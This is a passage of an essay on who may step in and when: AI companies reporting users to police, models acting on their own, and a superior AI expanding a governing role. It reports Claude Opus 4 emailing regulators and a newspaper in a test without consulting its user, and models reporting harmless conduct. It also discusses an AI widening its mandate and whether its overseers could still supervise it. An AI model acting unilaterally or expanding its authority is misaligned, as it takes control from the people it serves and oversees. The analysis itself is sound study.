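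Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting. In her letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for its police, better detection of banned users who return and regular checks on the software's thresholds. She also wrote that the company's criteria no longer require a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that under these criteria it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI had started to revise its criteria several months before the letter, but her letter does not mention any review of accounts that the company had already closed.

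British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in September 2026. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended contacting the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations. It wants damages and a court order to change how the company handles such conversations. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's complaint that the company would not give it the conversations. If the case goes ahead, a court may become the first outside body to examine how OpenAI applied its threshold for contacting the police.

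In July 2026 OpenAI also began to alert parents when it closes a linked teenager's account over violence. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes the alerts as a way to let families respond while protecting the teenager's privacy. The company does not intend them to cover fiction, gaming or general anger. The alerts partly fill the gap between a ban and a police report, but only for families who have linked their accounts. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 and will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. To judge whether the new threshold is right, outsiders would also need to know how many of those referred were harmless, and how many dangerous people the company saw and did not report.

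### Rules that users cannot see

Anthropic has reported users too, but has published less about when it does. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within six weeks. In August 2026 a man in San Francisco told Claude he had bought a rifle and meant to kill Anthropic's chief executive. He later said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested or charged him. The second user, a woman in Florida, wrote that she would attack a sheriff's office and later wrote that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and she said she used Claude as a diary.

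Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies explain what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold, though he does not think it should have stayed silent in either case. Its privacy policy lets it disclose information to the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to anyone. In the San Francisco case, the company was also judging a threat against its own staff. Most people would want it to call the police about that, but it is harder to be confident that it would react as quickly to a threat against a stranger.

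Asking an assistant whether it can report a conversation does not help much. Brinsa summarises a study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, who put five questions to two versions each of Claude, Baidu's ERNIE and Meta's Llama. Both versions of Claude answered that the model had no way to report a conversation, which was true of the model but left out much of what its maker could do. One version of ERNIE said that it automatically passed threats of violence to human moderators, but under the service's English-language terms the operator is not required to review anything. Llama differs because other companies can build products on it, and each must decide whether anyone reads its users' threats.

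Some users object to reporting of any kind. Futurism quotes a public defender, Stephen Hardwick, who worries about criminal defence lawyers, since they often write about crimes and owe their clients confidentiality. Altman's comparison with lawyers and doctors strengthens this objection. But those professions also have exceptions for serious danger. The difference is that lawyers and doctors don't write their own exceptions, whereas OpenAI writes the ones that apply to ChatGPT users.

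Pope Leo, who treats technology companies as the new highest level, would worry most about the lack of outside control. OpenAI sets the threshold, employs the reviewers and hears appeals from people whose accounts it has closed. The ICC, by contrast, has to publish its reasons and let a state contest them.

### A model that emailed the regulator

In the second kind of stepping in, the AI sends the message before any employee has read anything. Anthropic described the best-known example in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks released with the model in May 2025. Anthropic's testers set the model up as an information assistant at an invented pharmaceutical company and gave it access to email. They told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even where this conflicted with routine procedures.

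A simulated employee asked the model a simple question. While working on it, the model found documents, only loosely related to the question, suggesting that managers planned to hide from regulators 55 of the 142 serious adverse events in a drug trial. It wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, and copied in the financial regulator and a news organisation. It did all this in a single turn, before the user could intervene.

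The message was clear and specific, and if the documents had been real and complete, it might have saved lives. But the model skipped every less drastic step. It did not ask the user about the documents or look for a compliance officer, and it contacted a news outlet at the same time as the regulators. The memo it cited was dated 3 November and the managers planned to destroy the data on 14 November, so there may have been time to ask at least one question first.

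Anthropic thinks such reporting is "perhaps appropriate in principle" but could misfire if a model has incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action. In a separate announcement, Anthropic stressed that it had seen this behaviour only in tests, where Claude had unusually broad access to tools and special instructions to take initiative. According to the system card, however, testers also saw similar but less extreme actions after subtler instructions.

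### What makes a model report

Anthropic also measured how often its models took surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. Starting from 207 instructions, another AI system played a user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. A classifier then searched 414 of the resulting conversations for such actions.

| Model | Conversations with a surprising high-impact action, out of 414 | Share |
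|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 58 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45 | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 42 | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | 8.7% |

The classifier behind these figures counted other drastic actions as well as reporting to outsiders. The testers also chose situations likely to provoke such actions, so the figures do not show how often the models would take them in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative. Opus 4 acted on its own more often than the others, but Sonnet 4, released alongside it, did so least, so the behaviour does not simply increase with each new model.

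A later project, Anthropic's *Petri*, looked at what prompts the reporting. Petri is a tool that automates this sort of test, and its makers tried it on 14 leading models from several companies with 111 starting instructions. In one part of the study, the models worked as agents inside invented organisations and came across apparent misconduct. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that whether they disclosed it depended heavily on how much autonomy the testers had given them and how far the organisation's leaders were involved.

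The second of these is a sensible thing to respond to. If the managers are involved in the fraud, complaining to them is pointless, and an outside body has a better reason to step in. But some models also tried to report conduct that the testers had made explicitly harmless. This suggests that they were partly reacting to the familiar story of an employee who discovers a secret and exposes it, without properly weighing whether anybody would be hurt. That is a poor trigger for reporting, because it leads models to report harmless acts.

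Models also respond differently to the same task from one attempt to the next. *Why did my model do that*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test in which a model had to improve an email to investors for a company based in Myanmar. The files included a legal review showing that the main client used the company's product to monitor and target a whole population. Sometimes the model added this concern to the email, sometimes it refused the task, and sometimes it polished the email without mentioning the concern. Investors and people under surveillance should not have to depend on which of these the model does.

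The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, still reports cases in which the model tried to expose an organisation that was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic calls this "unintended behavior" in a passage quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, which proposes giving models a proper way to report. In the same passage, Anthropic still advises against giving such a model both powerful tools and information that looks like evidence of grave wrongdoing.

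### What the companies want their models to do

Claude's constitution sets out the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its models. Under the January 2026 version, a model that objects to a task should say so in the conversation, suggest an alternative, ask for further authority or decline to take part. Anthropic accepts that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe misconduct to an outside party without permission after exhausting its other options, but for now it wants Claude to more or less rule this out.

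The constitution gives three reasons for this rule: Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for dealing with such reports. It also describes how Claude's position differs from a human professional's. Claude often cannot check who it is talking to or pause to consult a colleague, and some people work hard to deceive it. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, so one error of judgment could recur across thousands of conversations. Anthropic concedes that the rule may require Claude to hold back where a conscientious professional would speak out.

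OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, reaches nearly the same conclusion by different reasoning. Under the late 2025 version, a model may pursue only aims that follow from its instructions and from the Spec itself. It may not make it an aim to preserve itself, gather resources, or enforce the law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. If someone may be in imminent danger, the model should try to prevent the harm through what it says to the user, but it should not act outside the conversation unless instructed to. As *AIs as Whistleblowers* notes, under the Spec, models should also control and disclose the side effects of their own actions, such as deleting a user's files, but that rule does not cover anyone else's conduct.

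Both companies let a model raise concerns and refuse to help, but neither lets it contact outsiders on its own authority. Anthropic's main reasons for this limit could weaken as models improve and institutions learn to handle their reports. OpenAI, however, holds that a model should not have law enforcement as a goal, so better judgment alone would not be enough to lift its rule.

The two kinds of stepping in give these answers to the five questions:

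| Question | OpenAI contacts someone | A model acts on its own initiative |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | For parents, acute distress or an account closed over violence. For police, an imminent and credible risk to others | A serious concern allows it to object or decline. Nothing allows it to contact outsiders without authority |
| Who judges? | Software flags a conversation and the company's staff decide | The model decides whether to object, and people decide on anything further |
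| What comes first? | Crisis lines and encouragement to seek help. For suicidal minors, parents before police | Raising the concern, suggesting alternatives, asking for authority |
| How far does it go? | A brief alert, a closed account or a police report | Refusing the task |
| When does it end? | An alert is one message. A ban lasts unless an appeal succeeds | When someone resolves the concern or gives the task to somebody else |

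The last row is the weakest in the first column. A company that contacts the police cannot take the report back and has no say in what they do with it. Hand-back hardly applies, because the company passes the matter on without ever taking over anyone's care. A mistaken report may affect a harmless person for years, and there is little anyone can do to correct it later. This is one reason to insist on human review before the report.

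### The people who get no help

A rule that stops a model from acting wrongly can also stop it from preventing harm. Axios mentions a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. The assistant did not encourage her, but it told nobody, whereas a human therapist would have had a duty to report the danger. In the drug-trial test, patients would have been the ones harmed by the model's silence. Both companies in effect rank "do not interfere" above "prevent harm", as the F-16's designers did, and the people harmed as a result did not agree to that ranking.

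The first reply is that others can still act when the model holds back. For ChatGPT's users, the company's reviewers can contact someone when the model may not. If someone in the 29-year-old's position had named a trusted contact, that person might now be told. It seems right that the software notices a problem, a person who can be held responsible decides what to do, and someone close to the user helps.

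The reply is much less convincing about the drug trial, where the danger comes from the organisation using the model and the people with authority over the task are hiding the deaths. If Claude raises its concern, it warns them, and if it declines, they can have someone else falsify the figures. Anthropic can still answer that a model cannot tell real fraud from faked evidence of it, and that anybody could plant false documents to get a model to report a rival. That is a strong reason not to let a model email journalists, but a weaker reason to stop it from telling someone whose job is to investigate.

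*AIs as Whistleblowers* builds on this difference. It proposes that AI companies give the models they use internally an official channel for reporting misconduct, such as theft or a breach of safety rules, and train them to use it. In one example, a model notices that someone has removed three cases from a safety test. The model should first read the history of the change, and should not file a report if it finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones. The model may investigate and inform, but people decide what to do, so its role falls well short of substitution.

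One argument for such a channel is that as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may know enough about the details to spot wrongdoing, and those who do can lose their jobs for reporting it. The post proposing the channel also discusses its risks at length. Badly calibrated models could make so many false reports that real ones are overlooked. A model might also need to hide notes from its user to avoid tipping off a suspect, and an untrustworthy model could use that private workspace to plan something worse. The post suggests letting reviewers and monitoring systems read these notes, which helps only if the reviewers are honest.

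A company has little reason to set up a channel that might expose its own leaders, so the post suggests that regulation may be necessary. It leaves open what a model should do if no trustworthy channel exists. Simple reversion would let the model write to anyone able to help. A rule closer to subsidiarity would have the model try the user and the organisation first, and would need an outside body, named beforehand, that could check the evidence before acting. Regulators accept reports from human employees on roughly these terms. Until they also accept them from AI models, the patients in the drug trial would depend on an employee reading the same files.

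## When the one stepping in is better at everything

Anthropic tells its models not to report wrongdoing to outsiders partly because the models' judgment is not yet good enough. That reason would no longer apply if an AI system had better judgment than the people around it. A lower body normally keeps a task it can do adequately, but compared with a system that does everything better, any hospital or government might seem to be failing.

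### An AI above governments

Tony Rost directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines an extreme case, which he does not recommend creating. It has five defining conditions:

1. An AI far more capable than any person or human institution, across a wide range of government work, holds a defined place in a system with several levels.
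2. A constitution limits its authority to a stated field, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty.
3. National, regional and local governments keep full authority over everything that nobody has expressly given to the AI.
4. Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or abolish the role.
5. People must reauthorise the arrangement at regular intervals.

Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to carry out its mandate, so the problems he finds do not depend on the AI being hostile.

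This looks like a good example of subsidiarity, because the AI does only what governments cannot do, and they can take the task back. Rost requires three things of such a role: that lower governments have shown they are incapable, that the role is no wider than their incapacity justifies, and that something effective stops the role from growing. He thinks the first requirement soon stops limiting the AI's role. If the AI is better than every government at virtually every task, "demonstrated incapacity" is "trivially satisfied" for an ever wider range of problems.

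### Three ways the role could grow

Suppose the AI's only job is to check that countries keep a treaty on dangerous viruses. Rost describes three ways this role could expand, and he expects all three to operate at the same time.

Governments might hand over more tasks voluntarily. Parliaments that see the AI inspect laboratories well might ask it to approve vaccines and, a few years later, to plan hospitals. Each vote is democratic and may be sensible, but after enough of them the national health ministries have little left to do. Rost proposes constitutional rigidity, which would make it hard to add new fields to the AI's remit by ordinary votes. It would also block some additions that people had good reason to want.

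A crisis could widen the AI's role without any vote. For example, if a virus escapes, the AI might close airports without authorisation. Once the outbreak ends, governments might approve the closures because they worked. This becomes more likely as the AI becomes more capable. Rost wants governments to write crisis protocols in advance, much as engineers decide before take-off when a computer may fly the aircraft. But a protocol can cover only the kinds of crisis that somebody has foreseen.

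The boundaries of the AI's role may also be unclear. Viruses travel with livestock, cargo and people, so the AI could give honest reasons for taking an interest in farming, ports and immigration. Rost proposes that an independent body decide where the AI's field ends. Its members would have to assess the AI's account of how these subjects are connected, and that account might be the best available.

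Rost sees the growth of the role as a problem that better institutions might solve. But he admits that the limits would have to hold even against a system that could show that widening its role would do good. His example of a helper who left on time is Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC and who resigned sixteen days later, when the military crisis was over. Rost points out that a Roman dictator was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him, and had to live among them afterwards.

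### A clinic that is good enough

Rost's finding about incapacity is weaker than his account of how the role would grow, because one body can be worse than another and still be capable.

Suppose a health authority requires clinics to diagnose 90 per cent of their patients correctly, and that one clinic manages 92 per cent where an AI would reach 99. A gap in the AI's favour is realistic. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a Harvard-led study in which o1-preview, already an old model, matched or outperformed well-trained doctors in demanding tests of diagnosis.

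| Rule | When the AI may take over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative test | The AI scores higher than the clinic | It may, because 99 is more than 92 |
| Sufficiency test with a fixed standard | The clinic scores below 90 | It may not, because 92 is more than 90 |
| Sufficiency test with a standard five points below the best available score | The clinic scores below 94 | It may, because 92 is less than 94 |

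Under a comparative test, the AI may take over the clinic's work because it would do it better. A fixed standard protects the clinic as long as it does the work well enough, however good the AI becomes. European Union law allows a higher body to step in only if the lower one cannot do the job sufficiently well and the higher one could do it better. An AI that is better at everything would always meet the second condition, so the clinic's protection would depend entirely on the first.

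The last row of the table shows how that protection can fail. If the standard is set *m* points below the AI's score, the AI may take over when *c* < *a* − *m*, where *c* is the clinic's score and *a* is the AI's. This is the same as *a* − *c* > *m*, so the test compares the clinic with the AI and allows the clinic to score up to *m* points lower. If the AI scored 96, the standard would be 91 and the clinic would pass. Once the AI improves to 99, the standard rises to 94 and the clinic fails, although it treats its patients exactly as well as before.

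Rost's finding therefore depends on whether the standard rises with what AI can do. He could reply that much of what governments do has no standard like 90 per cent. Nobody has set how well a country must predict epidemics, and without a standard, people tend to compare a government with the best performance they know of. That is a good reply for such tasks, and a reason to agree on standards before a more capable helper is available.

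### Why standards rise

Medical standards do rise as better results become possible, and patients would be worse off if they didn't. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. American professional bodies raised the minimum rate to 35 per cent in 2024, according to Healio's *New ACG, ASGE quality indicators for colonoscopy include 3 key updates* (2024), though they also changed which patients count. *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* (Schoenfeld, 2024) reports that they raised the target for average inspection time from six minutes to eight, partly because trials had shown that slower inspection finds more adenomas.

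He does not give AI as the reason for these changes, but evidence about AI could have the same effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI help and 36.7 per cent without it. If the professional bodies responded by raising the minimum to 40 per cent, the average doctor working without AI in those trials would fall below it.

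The courts may raise their expectations too. The law professor David Simon told Medical Economics (2025) that AI will probably reshape the standard of care, the measure courts use to judge negligence, though only gradually. Doctors might eventually have to defend a decision not to use AI. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor has a duty to rely on an AI system only if the institution has endorsed it and the doctor can learn enough about it to make an informed judgment. On this view, the AI's score of 99 would not by itself change what the clinic owed its patients.

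A higher standard also need not lead to a takeover. If the authority raised the standard to 95, positive subsidiarity would require it to offer the clinic help first, and the obvious help is to give the clinic's doctors the AI as an aid. Unfortunately, a good aid does not always improve doctors' diagnoses much. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74, while the model alone scored 92. This is limited evidence, since the trial tested an early model on written cases, but more capable models will not necessarily help doctors more.

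### When help lowers the clinic's score

Help can also cause a clinic to fall below a fixed standard. Suppose the authority keeps the standard at 90 and gives the clinic the AI as an aid. With its help, the doctors reach 97 per cent. But they get less practice on their own, and their unaided score drops from 92 to 89 over three years. If the authority then tests the doctors without the AI, the clinic fails, and there are grounds for the AI to take over a task that the doctors could do before it arrived. Calabria's long takeover raised the same suspicion, that the helper had prolonged the weakness that justified its staying.

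The most discussed evidence that this happens to professionals comes from Poland. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Zhou reports that the detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

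The European professional society recommends a rate of at least 25 per cent, according to *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software*. The Polish doctors' average therefore fell from above that minimum to below it, as the clinic's did. They would have missed the American minimum of 35 per cent even before they used AI, although the two figures do not cover the same kinds of patient. Whether AI seemed to make these doctors inadequate depends on which standard is applied.

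It is also uncertain whether AI caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a "contested first signal" and sets out the objections. The earlier and later patients differed, the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which makes the fall more worrying. But the groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured.

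A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least five millimetres.

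| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, and his colleagues suggest how both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. If so, a clinic could recover after hand-back, but this would not help a patient examined on the day the AI breaks down.

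The Norwegian result also offers only limited reassurance about tools that people come to depend on. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

There are hints from other professions that relying on automation can weaken skills. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had used an automated system, though not an AI one, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. She also reports a trial in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those who had used an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and the rest scored 67 per cent. The AI users had failed to learn something new rather than lost a skill they already had, but that still matters for the clinic's next generation of doctors.

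People who rely on AI may try less hard as well as know less. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had been using AI for reading problems solved 76 per cent of the final problems without it, compared with 89 per cent for people who had never had it. The people who had used AI also skipped more problems. But the participants were not professionals working in their own field. Sánchez concludes that the research on doctors does not establish how large or lasting the harm is, and the same seems true of the other professions.

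The kind of help probably matters. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a school experiment with nearly 1,000 mathematics students. Those who practised with an unrestricted chatbot later scored 17 per cent worse in an exam than those who practised without AI. An AI tutor designed to make students work through the problems did not have this effect. The tutor's design is close to Benedict XVI's idea that help should aim at emancipation. A clinic could apply the same idea by having doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.

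The authority should also keep the clinic's two scores apart. Patients receive aided care, so the aided score of 97 should decide whether anyone needs to step in. The unaided score of 89 is a warning that the clinic has become dependent on the AI. The authority should respond to that warning by giving the doctors more practice rather than giving the AI more of their work.

Some lost skills do not matter. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted by Tanner, worried that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Some 15 or 20 years later, he says they no longer need that skill, because the newer methods can deal with many of the complications. But in Rost's arrangement, human skill is the backup for the AI. Governments must be able to suspend the AI, and Rost notes that a formal power is not enough if they cannot use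 it in practice. If a government no longer employed anyone who could track an epidemic, it could vote to switch the AI off, but it would have nobody to watch for the next outbreak.

### The value of governing oneself

People have an interest in running their own affairs, which is another reason for a government to keep tasks that an AI would do better. Rost draws on Andreas Follesdal's idea that subsidiarity has two purposes. One is to put each task at the lowest level that can do it effectively, and a capable enough AI can always use this to argue for a larger role. The other is to protect self-government, which has value for a community even when someone else would get better results.

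Rost supports this with what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge gives someone the right to rule. A doctor may know better than her patient that he should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to lock up his cigarettes. Philip Pettit's theory of freedom leads to a similar conclusion. It holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. On this view, an AI that governed kindly would still dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it.

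The obvious reply is that self-government matters little when lives are at stake. Among 1,000 patients, the clinic gets 80 diagnoses wrong and the AI would get 10 wrong, so leaving the clinic in charge means 70 more wrong diagnoses. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* cites a study in which each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of later bowel cancer and of dying from it. If the same relationship held for the Polish doctors, a fall of six points would raise that risk by about a fifth. It would be hard to justify local control to those patients, especially since most of them had no say in how the clinic was run.

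Rost calls the argument from better results the strongest case for government by AI. The argument is very strong for the clinic, because doctors and patients want the same thing and any disagreement is about who can provide it. It is much weaker for a town council choosing between a new road and a new school, because the residents disagree about what the town should aim for, and a score of 99 can't settle that.

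The argument also requires that people can check the results themselves. In the clinic they can, because later tests and illnesses reveal which diagnoses were wrong. But if an AI managed relations between 50 countries, nobody could observe what would have happened without it. Rost adds that the AI might be the only one able to judge whether the chosen measures of success reflected what people valued. The claim that an AI would save lives is therefore harder to trust when the AI's authority is broad than when its task is narrow and has clear outcomes.

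Self-government allows people to vote to hand tasks over, and later voters inherit that decision. Rost's fifth condition gives those later voters a regular vote on whether to keep the AI, but the vote means little if the human institutions that used to do the work have closed.

### What administrative law would let people delegate

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law. Legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than the legislators who created them and the judges who review them, and that may drift from their purpose. Caputo's subject is narrower than Rost's, since he asks when people may leave decisions about governing AI to AI systems. Delegation works differently from subsidiarity, but his limits on delegation are useful for any helper that knows more than its supervisors.

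First, delegation should be specific. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and on "major questions" it must explicitly state the power it is delegating. A similar rule would slow the voluntary growth that worries Rost, because the AI could not use a vague mandate to enter a new field. Caputo would perhaps keep some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, entirely with people or at least under close human direction.

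Judges can also supervise an agency without being able to tell whether its decision was correct, by checking that it considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, not plausible ones made up afterwards. And people a new rule would affect can comment on it first, which makes the rule more legitimate and brings in local knowledge that the experts may lack.

Caputo gives the example of AI companies, which have to set thresholds for when a system needs a full risk evaluation. He thinks an AI could do the research and propose a threshold, if it had clear guidance, but an accountable person might still need to accept or reject it. A health authority could treat the clinic's standard the same way. The AI could estimate how many patients would benefit if the standard rose from 90 to 95, and an official would decide after hearing from doctors and patients. Otherwise, the AI would be setting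 the test for its own right to step in. Gareth Davies made a similar complaint about the European Union, which he said chooses the objectives it uses to justify acting.

Caputo accepts some delegation. He would let an AI decide how a company divides its limited staff and money for safety testing, if the AI explained its choices and a person approved any very large change. No legislature could do all the work of its agencies itself, and he thinks people will need AI to deal with the problems AI creates.

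Caputo and Rost differ most over whether people could supervise a much more capable system. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to understand an AI's reasons for acting better than anyone can understand a human official's, by examining the model's internal workings or the reasoning it writes down. Rost objects that current methods pick out individual features of a model without explaining its decisions. People might be unable to follow even a complete record of the AI's reasoning, and a judge would then struggle to tell its true reasons from plausible but false ones.

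Rost also expects the usual checks to fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint a better one. But both require legislators to judge the bank's performance, and they might not be able to judge the performance of a vastly more capable AI. This objection to Caputo's rules is serious for an AI that governs in Rost's sense, but much weaker for one that diagnoses patients, because the authority can count its mistakes. The authority would still need officials who understood diagnosis well enough to question the AI's advice on standards, so it would have reason to keep training some doctors to work without AI, even if their patients never needed them to.

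## One emergency run through every rule

The rules for stepping in come from settings as different as Calabria's hospitals and the cockpit of an F-16, so it helps to apply them all to one imaginary case. Mrs Ellis, 84, rents a flat from a housing association, a non-profit landlord. The association runs an AI agent that monitors the heating and alarms in its older tenants' flats. The agent can make calls, unlock doors and spend money by itself. If a tenant's heating fails in cold weather, the city's welfare service is supposed to check on them.

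On a Saturday night in January, Mrs Ellis's boiler stops. By 11 pm her flat has cooled to 15°C and is losing two degrees an hour. The agent rings the welfare service three times and nobody answers. It could now do any of six things:

1. Ask Mrs Ellis how she is, through the speaker on her alarm.
2. Call her daughter, who lives twenty minutes away.
3. Wake the association's on-call caretaker.
4. Call the city's duty officer, who is in charge of the welfare service at night.
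5. Call an ambulance.
6. Unlock her door and pay an emergency engineer to go in and mend the boiler.

### What each rule allows

Under simple reversion, the agent may go straight to the sixth option because the welfare service has failed and the agent is able to help. It does not have to speak to Mrs Ellis first, even though she may be sitting comfortably beside an electric heater. Its permission also does not end when the boiler works again, because the agent will be just as able to check on her next week.

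Catholic teaching starts with Mrs Ellis and the people around her. The legal scholar Robert Vischer describes an order in which families, neighbourhoods, churches and community groups come first, then city or state governments, and the national government last, so the daughter or a neighbour with a spare heater would come before the city's duty officer. If none of them could help, the popes' conditions would allow the association to do the job itself because the need is urgent, but only briefly. It could send the engineer, but not keep control of her thermostat afterwards. Benedict XVI's standard would also have someone show her how to restart the boiler.

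The Italian rule for takeovers points to the fourth option. Only a body above the welfare service may take over from it, and the association is not above any part of the city. The duty officer could give the service a short deadline, hear its explanation and then send another team. If the danger was too urgent, the officer could skip the first two steps. The team could do what the service owed Mrs Ellis, such as checking on her and getting her warm, but it could not use the visit to decide whether she should still live alone.

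European Union law does not authorise any intervention on Saturday night. The first half of its test is met, because the welfare service is not doing enough. But the association must also be able to do better because of the scale or effects of the action, and a single cold flat does not need large-scale action. Being quicker than a welfare officer is not enough to justify the agent stepping in. The test is better suited to deciding whether the association should take over winter checks in all 3,000 of its flats.

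Under the International Criminal Court's rule, the agent would first check whether anyone was already dealing with the same tenant and the same problem. If the daughter was on her way with a heater, the association would have to leave it to her, even if its engineer would do better. If nobody was acting, it would not matter whether the service was unable or unwilling to act. But someone independent would have to weigh the evidence, and three unanswered calls are weak evidence of inaction, since a welfare officer may be driving to the flat and not answering her phone. The association would take over only this tenant's case, and the service could ask for it back if the facts changed.

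Aircraft engineers would write the rule before winter. A rule modelled on Autoland would have the agent ask "Are you all right?", allow two minutes for an answer and then take one fixed action, which Mrs Ellis could cancel. A rule modelled on the F-16's system would have the agent wait to act until the last moment when help could still reach her. The agent should also report only what it knows, in this case "no answer from the tenant", to avoid a mistake like Autoland's announcement in Colorado.

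The AI companies' rules would let the agent speak to Mrs Ellis, raise the problem with the association's staff and ask for authority to do more. It could not contact outsiders on its own initiative, but the association could instruct it in advance to call the daughter or an ambulance under stated conditions. Without that instruction, if the caretaker slept through his phone, the agent could only keep trying to reach him. Simple reversion does clearly better here because it would let the agent call the ambulance.

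| Rule | What triggers it? | Who judges? | What comes first? | How far may the help go? | When does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversion | The welfare service fails, for any reason | Each possible helper | Nothing | Anything that works | Not stated |
| Catholic teaching | Mrs Ellis and those near her cannot manage | Not stated | Support, though in no fixed order | The whole task, if the need is exceptional and urgent | When they can manage again, but nobody enforces this |
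| European Union law | The service cannot do enough, and the association would do better because of scale or effects | The association, then a court if someone sues | No lighter step | As far as both conditions hold | When the association chooses |
| Italian takeover | Danger to safety, or care below the minimum | The city | A deadline and a hearing, unless there is no time | What the service owed her | No fixed end |
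| International Criminal Court | Nobody is genuinely dealing with her case | Independent judges | A check on who is already acting | This tenant and this problem | When the judges accept that the facts have changed |
| Aircraft systems | A sign that engineers chose beforehand | The agent, by a fixed rule | A question, with time to cancel | One planned response | When she cancels or the response is complete |
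| AI companies' rules for models | A concern to raise, or an instruction to act | The association's staff | Speaking to her, then to staff | What staff have authorised | When staff take over |

### Where the rules agree and where they part

All seven rules have a trigger, and all except simple reversion protect the first body before anyone replaces it, through a deadline, a countdown or a check on whether that body is already coping. Most of the rules also favour lighter help, but few require it, so "lighter help first" fits the Catholic texts and English child-care law better than subsidiarity in general.

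The rules differ most over who judges. In the flat, the best judge is probably the caretaker or the duty officer, because both can answer a phone within minutes and don't have to rely on the agent's own view of whether it should act. A court would be more independent but would not sit until Monday.

They also differ over whether an outside body may act just because it would do the job better. This matters little on Saturday night, when the welfare service is doing nothing, but a great deal on Monday, when its phone line works again. The agent may still notice cold flats sooner than any welfare officer. A purely comparative test would let the agent keep the checks, whereas Catholic teaching and the International Criminal Court's rule would return them to the welfare service once it was adequate. The city might still hand the checks to the agent after seeing how well it did them, which is the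 voluntary growth that Rost expects.

Only the aircraft rules give the person being helped a direct way to end the help. Italy's rule has nothing comparable, as Calabria found. The association could borrow the idea by giving Mrs Ellis a cancel button and having the agent's emergency powers lapse at nine the next morning unless a named manager renews them.

### If Mrs Ellis says no

So far Mrs Ellis has been silent. In another version of the case, with the flat at 13°C, she answers the speaker, says she is warm enough in bed and tells the agent not to send anybody.

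Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli want subsidiarity to go "all the way down" to the individual, which they say could mean either that an arrangement must serve individuals' interests or that individuals are the final judges of what their interests are. On the first reading, the association could send the engineer in against her wishes if she was in enough danger. On the second, it could not, as long as she understood the risk.

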